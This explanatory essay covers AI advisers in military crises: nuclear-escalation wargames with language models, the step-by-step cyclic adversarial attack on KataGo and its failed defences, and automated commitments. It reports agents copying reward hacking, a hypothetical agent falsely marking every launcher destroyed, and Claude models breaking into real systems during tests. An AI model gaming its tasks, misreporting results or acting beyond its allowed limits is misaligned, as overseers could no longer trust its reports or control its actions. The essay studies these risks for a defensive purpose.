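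GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a different model cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. If a model uses a nuclear weapon in 2 per cent of its decisions, the chance that it does so at least once in a game of 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games, is

$$1-0.98^{16}\approx 28\%.$$

That is still well below the 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. Unlike the single questions, the games also had an opponent who escalated, a running score, and a record of earlier threats and betrayals. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only 4.2 points. Alarming words therefore seem to have had a modest effect on it, and the larger change in Payne's games probably also required the model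 to be losing.

The country the model was advising made more difference. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. This gap may reflect real differences between states' nuclear policies rather than bias. In a follow-up test, some models referred to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

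### What such games can reveal about people

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as wargames. A wargame is a way to study how people judge an uncertain situation, including which intelligence they discount and how arguing with colleagues changes their minds. What the players say afterward about their thinking is often the most useful part. Replacing the players with models removes the human judgment that the game was meant to study, so the game produces evidence about the models instead.

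One proposed explanation for the models' escalation is that they learn strategy from what strategists have published, and the classic books are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private conversations that never reach the training data.

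The objection to the method is sound if the aim is to forecast what Washington and Beijing would do. Payne largely accepts it, since he calls his subject "machine psychology", but he also hopes that researchers can use such simulations to study real crises once they know where models resemble people. Lamparth and colleagues' results suggest that learning this will be hard, because a model can match people on many actions and still differ on whether to open fire.

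It is plausible that models learn to escalate from the published literature they are trained on, but nobody has tested this directly. The GPT-4 version without human feedback had little besides published text to shape its behaviour, and it escalated most, as this explanation would predict. However, companies presumably train their models on many of the same books, and the models still behave very differently, so later training must matter too. Panda and Reddie write that Payne blames training on human feedback for escalation, but he credits it with GPT-5.2's restraint. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute and concluded that the cause is still unknown.

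Panda and Reddie think language models are better used to help people run wargames. A model can write scenario updates, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, suggest how an adversary might respond, and look for patterns in hundreds of pages of notes.

### Taking a model's advice

The objection matters less to a government consulting a model, because the government needs to know how the model behaves. Suppose the neighbour announces that it will annex the occupied port at the end of the month, and the owner's ministers ask a language model what to do. The model may recommend something harsher than it would have without the deadline. The ministers can check by asking again with the deadline removed. If the advice changes a great deal, they should find out whether the deadline really leaves them fewer choices or only makes the situation sound more urgent.

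They should also ask a model the same question more than once. When Jensen and colleagues repeated each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of questions. On 21 per cent of questions, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer could be one the model would give only one time in five. Consistency does not prove good judgement, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the test and also chose nuclear use most often.

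A model may also leave out concessions unless the user asks about them. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with an option to reject the whole list and propose something else. The models took that option in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The port's owner could ask specifically what it might offer the neighbour, and what would happen if it accepted the loss of the port.

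A crisis may leave little time for checks like these. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, says that very short timelines may give military planners a stronger incentive to rely on AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI advice can amplify leaders' blind spots and speed up escalation. If Payne's result for GPT-5.2 holds more widely, a deadline could make leaders depend more on a model just when it is most likely to recommend escalation.

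The experiments do not measure that combined effect, because no person in them received a model's advice and decided whether to follow it. Payne's games were also few and used three models that newer ones have since replaced. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, points out that the games were all in English. They are better evidence that an AI adviser's behavior can change sharply with the situation than of how any current model will behave.

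### Simple measures against escalation

Users can make a model less aggressive without retraining it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed, using the version with no initial conflict. Their model was Mistral-7B, a small one with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to control. They changed either the temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are, or fewer than 50 words of the instructions. Each version ran ten times, and the score rose with the severity of the actions that the countries took:

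| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Think privately about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think privately about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the instructions lowered the score by only 8 per cent, far less than asking the model to work through de-escalation before acting. With the de-escalation instruction, there were no nuclear attacks. The original version had averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six in total across ten games of eight countries, so the result is encouraging but rests on few cases.

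Lower temperature helps only if the model already prefers the milder action. Treat the choice between talks and a strike as a single word. If the model gives the strike a probability of 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.69.$$

A model that leans towards striking would then do so more consistently.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment used one small model and one scenario, and their score did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a country that peacefully gave up everything would have scored very well. All eight countries also received the same new instructions at once, whereas a real government can tell its own AI adviser to look for ways to de-escalate but cannot instruct its rival's. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against opponents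 that did not, and it lost every time.

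## Why strong systems fail in situations people handle easily

In Payne's open-ended crises, GPT-5.2 lost because its opponents discovered how much it would put up with. Opponents can find weaknesses in far stronger machines too. The best-documented case is KataGo, a program that plays Go much better than any person. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start in each game. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that before the match Shin had called it impossible to beat AI on even terms. Yet a few years earlier Kellin Pelrine, an AI researcher and strong Go player, gave a KataGo program a nine-stone head start and still won, using a method copied from another program that loses to amateurs.

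### How the attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 361-point grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is removed from the board.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which had learned by self-play. The attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It began with random moves against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. The team ran KataGo's network on any position they chose but never used its internal settings, so anyone with a copy of a program could attack it the same way.

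The attacker's first discovery was a cheap trick. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passed too, which ends the game. This won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and the training took 0.13 per cent of the computing that KataGo's own training had used. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker against the patched program, this time with 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. It found the cyclic attack:

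1. The attacker builds a small group of stones that KataGo can surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties, and KataGo does not defend it in time.
5. The whole ring comes off the board.

Most of the sample wins against KataGo on the project's *Cyclic attack* web page are by more than 100 points. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture.

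### What the network misjudges

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a forum discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network can easily count liberties by keeping a running total along the group. If there are three liberties to the east and one here, it passes a total of four to the west. This works for a chain of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, however, the total returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again.

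Suppose the ring has six liberties and the attacker's stones around it have eight. Each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first, so the ring is losing and needs help at once. If a system counts around the ring twice, it gets 12 liberties, and the ring looks safe.

Wu was a little over 70 per cent confident that something like this was happening. The best evidence was that KataGo stopped misjudging the position when Wu changed a few stones so that the ring no longer closed, even though the inner group was still surrounded. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so a sloppy way of counting did almost no harm to KataGo's play during training.

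Wu found the same error in three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but both programs are stronger than any human player, and the attacker can't beat someone who teaches beginners at a club. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, with no computer help.

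### Why more search helps only partly

KataGo can examine more continuations before it moves, and this does help. The attacker's results against the original network, before any defence, were:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo already plays much better than the best people. With ten million, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and the attacker, which used only 600, still won most of the time. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they are rough.

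Search does little to correct the mistake because it relies on the network that makes it. Each simulation ends with the value network's estimate, and if the network rates every position with a ring as safe, averaging a million of those estimates gives the same wrong answer. Search corrects the error only when it reaches positions so close to the capture that the network evaluates them correctly.

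The capture can be a long way off. *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's website, describes move by move a game in which the ring was beyond saving at move 283 and came off the board 52 moves later, at move 335. If a search considered just two options at every step, ten million simulations would cover all the possibilities only about 22 moves deep. A real search goes deeper along some lines, but the policy network chooses those lines, and a network that rates the ring as safe is unlikely to suggest moves that rescue it.

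### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by training on the attack. From December 2022 they started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move.

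In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found new kinds of ring and an attack that uses no ring, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The gift attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

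The researchers' own defence was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this nine times. The final KataGo almost always beat every earlier attacker, but a new one trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing beat it in 81 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 simulations that attacker won only 4 per cent, so the training had made KataGo harder to beat. A different attacker, trained with 26 per cent of KataGo's computing, succeeded at much higher simulation counts.

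They also tried a different architecture. A vision transformer lets every point on the board exchange information with every other point within a single layer, so it has no need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it played at about the level of the best professionals. If Wu's account of the counting were the whole story, this program should have coped with rings. Newly trained attackers beat all of the defended programs, each running 65,536 simulations a move:

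| Defended program | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, after training on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, after more such training | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language summary. Each program faced a different attacker, so the numbers are not a ranking of the defences.

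Every defence handled the attack it had trained against but failed against a variation of it. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but Tseng and colleagues say a person would find them all about equally easy to deal with. Someone who has lost one ring knows to count the liberties of the next, whereas the networks seem to have learned only about particular rings.

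Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these failures, because a program that only plays itself gets little variety. The rarity of the positions is probably a larger cause. Wu's point that rings of stones hardly ever occur in training applies to transformers as much as to convolutional networks, so it still holds even though the other half of the explanation failed.

### Where this stands in 2026

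The newest evidence on rings is mildly encouraging. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two architectures in one network. They played 30 games against the original attacker from each of 24 positions that already had a ring on the board. The mixed network lost 24 per cent of its games, and a purely convolutional one lost 70 per cent. But they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every earlier defence had also looked good until somebody trained a new attacker against it.

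KataGo itself moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that they play much better and misread fewer complicated fights. But KataGo was already strong when it mishandled rings, so this leaves open whether the new networks can handle them. Shin's victory doesn't settle the question either, because Shin won the deciding game by building territory in the ordinary way.

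Wang and colleagues admit that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Programs for games with hidden pieces, such as DeepNash and Ataraxos, learn by methods that aim more directly to make them hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think such methods might find and remove flaws like this one, but the idea needs testing. A serious test would take a lot of computing, since the cyclic attacker needed about six years of computing on a single graphics chip.

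### Rare situations and enemies who create them

A test score is an average over situations. If situation $s$ makes up a share $f(s)$ of the cases and the system fails in it at a rate $e(s)$, the overall failure rate is

$$\sum_s f(s)\,e(s).$$

Suppose that software on the port owner's drones recognises only 5 per cent of missile launchers that are draped in farm netting and parked beside a silo, but 98 per cent of all others. If one launcher in 1,000 is hidden this way, the software scores 97.9 per cent overall. Fixing the weakness completely would raise the score to 98.0, so a developer judged on the score has almost no reason to do it. But if the neighbour's crews notice that launchers beside silos survive, they will hide all their launchers this way. The share of launchers hidden like this, $f$, then rises from 0.001 to 1, and the software recognises only 5 per cent of the neighbour's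 launchers.

Weather can have the same effect. If the developer collected all the pictures in summer, the first snowfall changes every picture at once, and the test score does not measure performance in snow. An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for the worst case and moves on to another as soon as the developer fixes the first. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against neural networks, argues that defences usually stop one particular attack and seldom resist others, while an attacker has to find only one gap.

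Ordinary use is a poor way to find such gaps. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019 before Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, and apparently none of them had exploited it. Developers can search for gaps deliberately, as the enemy will. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations a trained system handles badly and does not require training an opponent first.

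Attacks are also becoming easier to produce. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks on self-driving software in a simulator while another agent wrote the defences. They worked over eight rounds, with up to 40 minutes for each session. The car had to drive 60 metres along a clear road. In 40 attempts it arrived 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed six times. The researchers made only one trial run without an attack, so some failures may have come from the defender's changes to the software.

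Sometimes the unfamiliar condition is that the situation is real. Anthropic (2026) reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it.

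### A thousand machines with one flaw

Suppose the port's owner has 1,000 air-defence crews, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, and that their failures have nothing to do with one another. The owner loses ten crews a day on average, and more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. Now replace them with 1,000 identical machines that share a flaw, and suppose the conditions that trigger it occur on 1 per cent of days. The average loss is still ten a day. But the owner loses none on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 on the other. Over a 30-day campaign the chance of at least one such day is

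$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%.$$

Engineers use the term common-mode failure when several systems fail from the same cause. An army can replace ten crews overnight, but it may lose its airfields if such a failure leaves it without air defence for a day.

Most real cases lie between these two. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the failures of any two machines, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. For $n$ machines that each fail with probability $p$, the typical size of the swing around the average (the standard deviation) is

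$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

If 1,000 machines each fail with probability $p=0.01$, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when the correlation between failures is $\rho=0$, 10 when $\rho=0.01$, 32 when $\rho=0.1$ and 99 when $\rho=1$. A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in a trial of a few machines, roughly triples the standard deviation.

Buying from several suppliers should lower $\rho$, but perhaps by less than a ministry would hope. People have used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt, which separate teams built with similar networks and similar training. The 1 per cent is also only an average over days that nobody chose. An enemy who has found the trigger can choose the day, and will presumably wait until the bombers are ready.

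Identical machines also have an advantage, because one correction fixes all of them, while 1,000 crews would each have to learn it. How much this helps depends on whether the correction also covers the next variation of the situation.

### Agents that copy one another

Machines that start out independent can still fail together if they watch one another work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, pick up cheating from one another.

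This matters most for work that nobody checks right away. For example, software agents might assess the damage after each strike on the coast road, and one of them might close its cases by marking every launcher as destroyed. If the other agents can read its reports, they may repeat the error, and a commander who compares several assessments to be safe will find that they agree.

### How people fail

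People make many mistakes that these machines don't. In the first game of the July match, Shin's chance of winning briefly passed 99 per cent before one bad move in a corner lost the game. Crews who have been awake for three nights miss things on a radar screen, and frightened crews fire too early or abandon their posts. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, and in ordinary conditions it may well do better than any of these people.

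People's mistakes vary. Shin won the next game two days later, whereas KataGo kept losing ring-shaped groups of stones until its developers changed the network. One crew may misread a signal and another may load the wrong missile, and a neighbouring crew may notice the mistake. The enemy gains from these errors but cannot plan on them.

Human failures are not independent either. Crews learn from the same manual, act on the same faulty intelligence and lose sleep in the same raids, and panic can spread through a unit in minutes. A fair comparison would use $\rho$ for both people and machines, but nobody has measured either value for an army. Still, it seems unlikely that a thousand crews would all fail to see the same truck.

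People also need very little information to correct a blind spot. A single message that the enemy is hiding launchers under farm netting changes what every crew looks for that evening, whatever the colour of the netting or the shape of the silo. A language model, unlike KataGo, can read the same message. It is less certain that the model will then act differently, since GPT-5.2 often described its own difficulty correctly in Payne's games and carried on as before.

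## Whether commanders and adversaries can predict a machine

A commander who warns crews about launchers hidden under farm netting can roughly predict how they will respond. A language model's response to the same message is harder to predict. An adversary's government also needs to predict the machines, because its next move depends on what it expects the other side's drones and missiles to do. Where both sides use automatic weapons, one machine can trigger another before anyone has had time to predict what either will do.

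### The same question twice

Suppose the neighbour shells one of the owner's patrol boats, and the staff ask a language model which of five responses to recommend. If they ask again an hour later, when nothing has changed, they may get a different answer, because random sampling can produce an unlikely word early on that changes the rest of the answer.

Jensen and colleagues put nuclear scenarios to eight models and asked each question five times. When a model's answers differed, often only one departed from the rest. On one question, for example, Llama recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. At least four answers agreed on 67 per cent of the escalation questions. Random sampling may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, and models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

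Staff can easily miss the odd answer. If a model recommends an attack one time in ten, the chance that they ask five times and never see that recommendation is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%.$$

Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers vary less. In the game that Elbaum and Panter ran, a country's escalation score ranged from about 1 to 12 at a temperature of 1, and from about 1 to 5 at 0.01. But this only reduces variation between answers to the same prompt, and staff officers do not all phrase a question the same way. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing models' answers, adding a full stop to the prompt produced an answer that overlapped with the original by only 33 per cent. Some of that difference may be due to sampling. Two answers can also share few words and still recommend the same thing, so the commander needs to know whether the recommendation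 changes.

### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent tested how much the decision depends on the language of the question. Nine models advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, in a contest over a resource with Beta, which had none. The prompt listed nine rounds of past moves and asked for the tenth and last. A nuclear launch would win at once, with no possible retaliation, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Touchent ran every version 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch at these rates:

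| Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

When the two countries were level, translating the question into Japanese changed a launch from almost certain to unlikely. The other models had no common pattern. When Alpha was winning easily, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 53 per cent of the time in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and every time in French and Portuguese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two-thirds of runs regardless of the language or Alpha's position.

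Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version in which Alpha was winning easily. With an English prompt, the model launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning therefore affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. Telling the model that it must think and write in English also raised the rate from the 40 per cent produced by the same English prompt without that instruction, although the model would presumably have used English anyway.

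Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and that models draw on this writing when they reason in Japanese. When Alpha was winning easily, Claude Sonnet used moral language in 80 per cent of its Japanese answers and 43 per cent of its English ones. However, the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 answers across all the models. Nobody outside the companies can check the explanation against the training data. Another Claude model translated the prompts and may have changed their tone, but that cannot explain the 37 per cent figure, which came from an English prompt.

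The launch rates are poor evidence of what these models would recommend in a real crisis, because the game rewarded launching and did not penalize it. The differences between languages are worrying because the port's owner and its ally could consult the same model in their own languages, get opposite advice, and each think the other had misjudged the situation.

### After an update

A commander's knowledge of how a model behaves can suddenly become outdated. Touchent warns that companies may change a model without notice, so the rates measured in the experiments on 1 March 2026 may not be reproducible. Models in the same family can also differ widely. In English, with the countries level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 per cent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 33 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 never.

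An armed force that runs its own copy of a model can refuse updates. The model then keeps the behavior the officers know, along with any weakness the enemy has found. If the force accepts an update, the officers have to learn the model's behavior again, perhaps in the middle of a war.

### Testing in advance

People are inconsistent too. The same officer may approve a strike one day and reject a similar one the next, after a bad night. A roundtable in the Texas National Security Review points out that machines are far better than people at keeping to fixed parameters. Air-defence software with a rule against firing at anything slower than a certain speed will apply it just as strictly on the tenth night of raids as on the first. Engineers can also put such a rule around a language model, so that no recommendation outside the limits reaches a weapon.

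A machine is also much easier to test. If a model gives an unacceptable answer 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing none in 300 attempts is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 5\%.$$

If a model gives 300 acceptable answers in a row to the same crisis, that is good evidence that its failure rate in that crisis is below 1 per cent. No ministry could put a general through 300 repeats of one crisis, and the general would remember the earlier ones. Staff can also change the model's instructions and measure the effect, as Elbaum and Panter did.

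But the 300 answers are evidence only about the wording, language and model version that the staff tested. This is a small problem for a battery, because engineers can test nearly every combination of an object's speed, height and direction that matters, but a serious one for advice in a crisis, where the description of events is new every time. The case for machine consistency is therefore strongest for the narrow defensive tasks that armed forces handed over to machines decades ago.

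### What an opponent can read from a machine

A commander can want a machine to be predictable to its owner and unpredictable to the enemy. In the depot raid, software could choose its target at random, raiding North a third of the time. The owner would know the odds, but knowing them would not help the neighbour. In a crisis, the owner usually wants the machine to be more predictable to the neighbour, so that the neighbour knows which actions will bring a response and that it will be safe if it holds back.

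Governments infer each other's intentions partly from restraint, delay and risk. If a neighbour's air-defence battery tracks a reconnaissance aircraft for ten minutes without firing, the aircraft's owner may conclude that somebody chose not to fire. A cabinet that takes three days to answer an offer is probably divided or tempted to accept. A government that sends a warship with 200 sailors towards a port shows more resolve than one that sends an uncrewed boat, because it has put lives at risk.

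Suppose the owner thinks the neighbour is equally likely to be frightened or aggressive. A crew serving a frightened government would hold its fire nine times in ten, and a crew serving an aggressive one three times in ten. After the crew holds its fire, the probability that the government is frightened is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.3}=75\%.$$

Now suppose that software runs the battery on months-old settings and holds fire six times in ten, regardless of what the government wants this week. The probability stays at 50 per cent. The aircraft came home safely in both cases, but its owner could learn about the neighbour's present intentions only from the crew's restraint.

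Automation also makes delays and losses less informative. A two-second response from software does not show whether its government has doubts, and the loss of a cheap drone shows little about what a government would sacrifice. Jervis's cases show that people often misread such signs, so automation weakens a source of information that was already unreliable.

But people still choose a machine's settings, and an opponent who can see those choices can learn from them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players switched their forces to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had autonomous weapons. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better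 than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment. It expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the organisers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The game escalated until people in the scenario died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". This was one exploratory game, and the imaginary machines behaved only as its organisers and players assumed they would. It is better evidence of how people respond to such weapons than of how the weapons would behave.

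### Commitment and the game of chicken

A machine that cannot change its mind has one advantage as a signal, which follows from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose the payoffs to one driver are:

| | The other yields | The other stands |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −1 |
| Stand | +1 | −10 |

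If the other driver yields with probability $y$, standing is worth $y-10(1-y)=11y-10$ on average, and yielding is worth $-(1-y)=y-1$. Standing is better only when

$$11y-10>y-1,\qquad y>0.9.$$

The game is in equilibrium when each driver stands one time in ten. They then crash in one game out of 100, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

Schelling saw that a driver can win by giving up the ability to swerve. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, and swerves. If the wheel goes out unseen, the other still drives straight one time in ten, and the driver without a wheel expects $0.9\times1-0.1\times10=-0.1$, the same as before. If both drivers do it unseen, they are certain to crash.

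An automatic weapon can commit a government to a course of action, like the missing steering wheel in a game of chicken. Suppose the neighbour programs its coastal missiles to fire at any vessel that crosses a line outside the port. If the owner knows and believes this, it must choose between staying out and losing ships. But if the owner has secretly programmed uncrewed boats to break through at dawn and sink anything that fires on them, neither government will get the chance to back down. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a world war that starts this way, with each automated response crossing another of the other side's programmed red lines. The scenario is speculative, but it requires only two commitments that neither side can see or stop.

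An automatic system is harder to show to an adversary than a steering wheel lying in the road. The neighbour could announce such a system but keep a hidden off switch, or build a real one and fail to convince anybody. The system may also fire by mistake. With the payoffs above, a commitment that the other driver is sure to believe is worth having if the chance of a mistaken crash is below 10 per cent. If the loss from a crash is 1,000 instead of 10, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent.

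### Automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the last decision. In September 1983 another Soviet system, for early warning, wrongly reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and did not report it up the chain of command, a human check that an automatic launch system relying on the same warning would not have had.

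Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Respondents read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the explicit threat, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack.

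Among 800 members of the British public, the automatic version raised the perceived probability of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and of an accidental launch by 13 points, compared with the version in which Putin decides. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz ran a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, that left out a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. The automatic threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

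The third experiment used 117 Members of Parliament. They put the probability of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer decided, and saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down from an unprecedented threat.

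This modestly supports Schelling's logic. The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be the hardest thing to establish in a real crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, Russia is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and they fear that its bargaining advantage could tempt a government to adopt it.

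### Machines reacting to machines

In RAND's wargame, speed caused escalation that the players had not intended. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without realising how the other will take it. Two automatic systems can produce the inadvertent kind within seconds, even if both work exactly as designed.

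The usual example comes from the American stock market. On 6 May 2010 the main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, according to a joint report by the SEC, the American securities regulator, and the regulator of futures markets. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) puts the temporary loss at about $1 trillion. The regulators explained this "flash crash" as follows:

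1. A fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts that track the value of large American companies. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
2. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and, finding few other buyers, quickly resold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more.
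3. This reselling raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands $m$ times within a minute. Each sale then leads to $0.09m$ further sales in the next minute, so sales grow from one minute to the next once $m$ is above about 11. This required no defect in any program, so it was not a common-mode failure, and testing each program separately would not have revealed the problem. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the regulators' account is not universally accepted.

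CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war" that would begin the same way. Suppose the owner's patrol drones have orders to move closer to anything that tracks them by radar, and the neighbour's batteries have orders to track anything that moves closer and to fire at ten kilometres. Each rule sounds cautious to someone who doesn't know the other, but together they lead to shooting every time the drones and batteries meet.

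War differs from the market in ways that make it more dangerous. The exchange's software stopped the slide by pausing trading for five seconds, but nobody can pause both sides in a war. Prices could recover because the companies were worth about the same as they had been that morning, whereas sunken ships and dead sailors stay lost and may change what each government is fighting for. Fighting is also slower than trading in most respects, which gives people time to intervene. A program can resell a contract thousands of times a minute, while a battery runs out of missiles and an aircraft has to land to rearm. Cyberattacks and missile salvos against automatic defences come closer to market speed.

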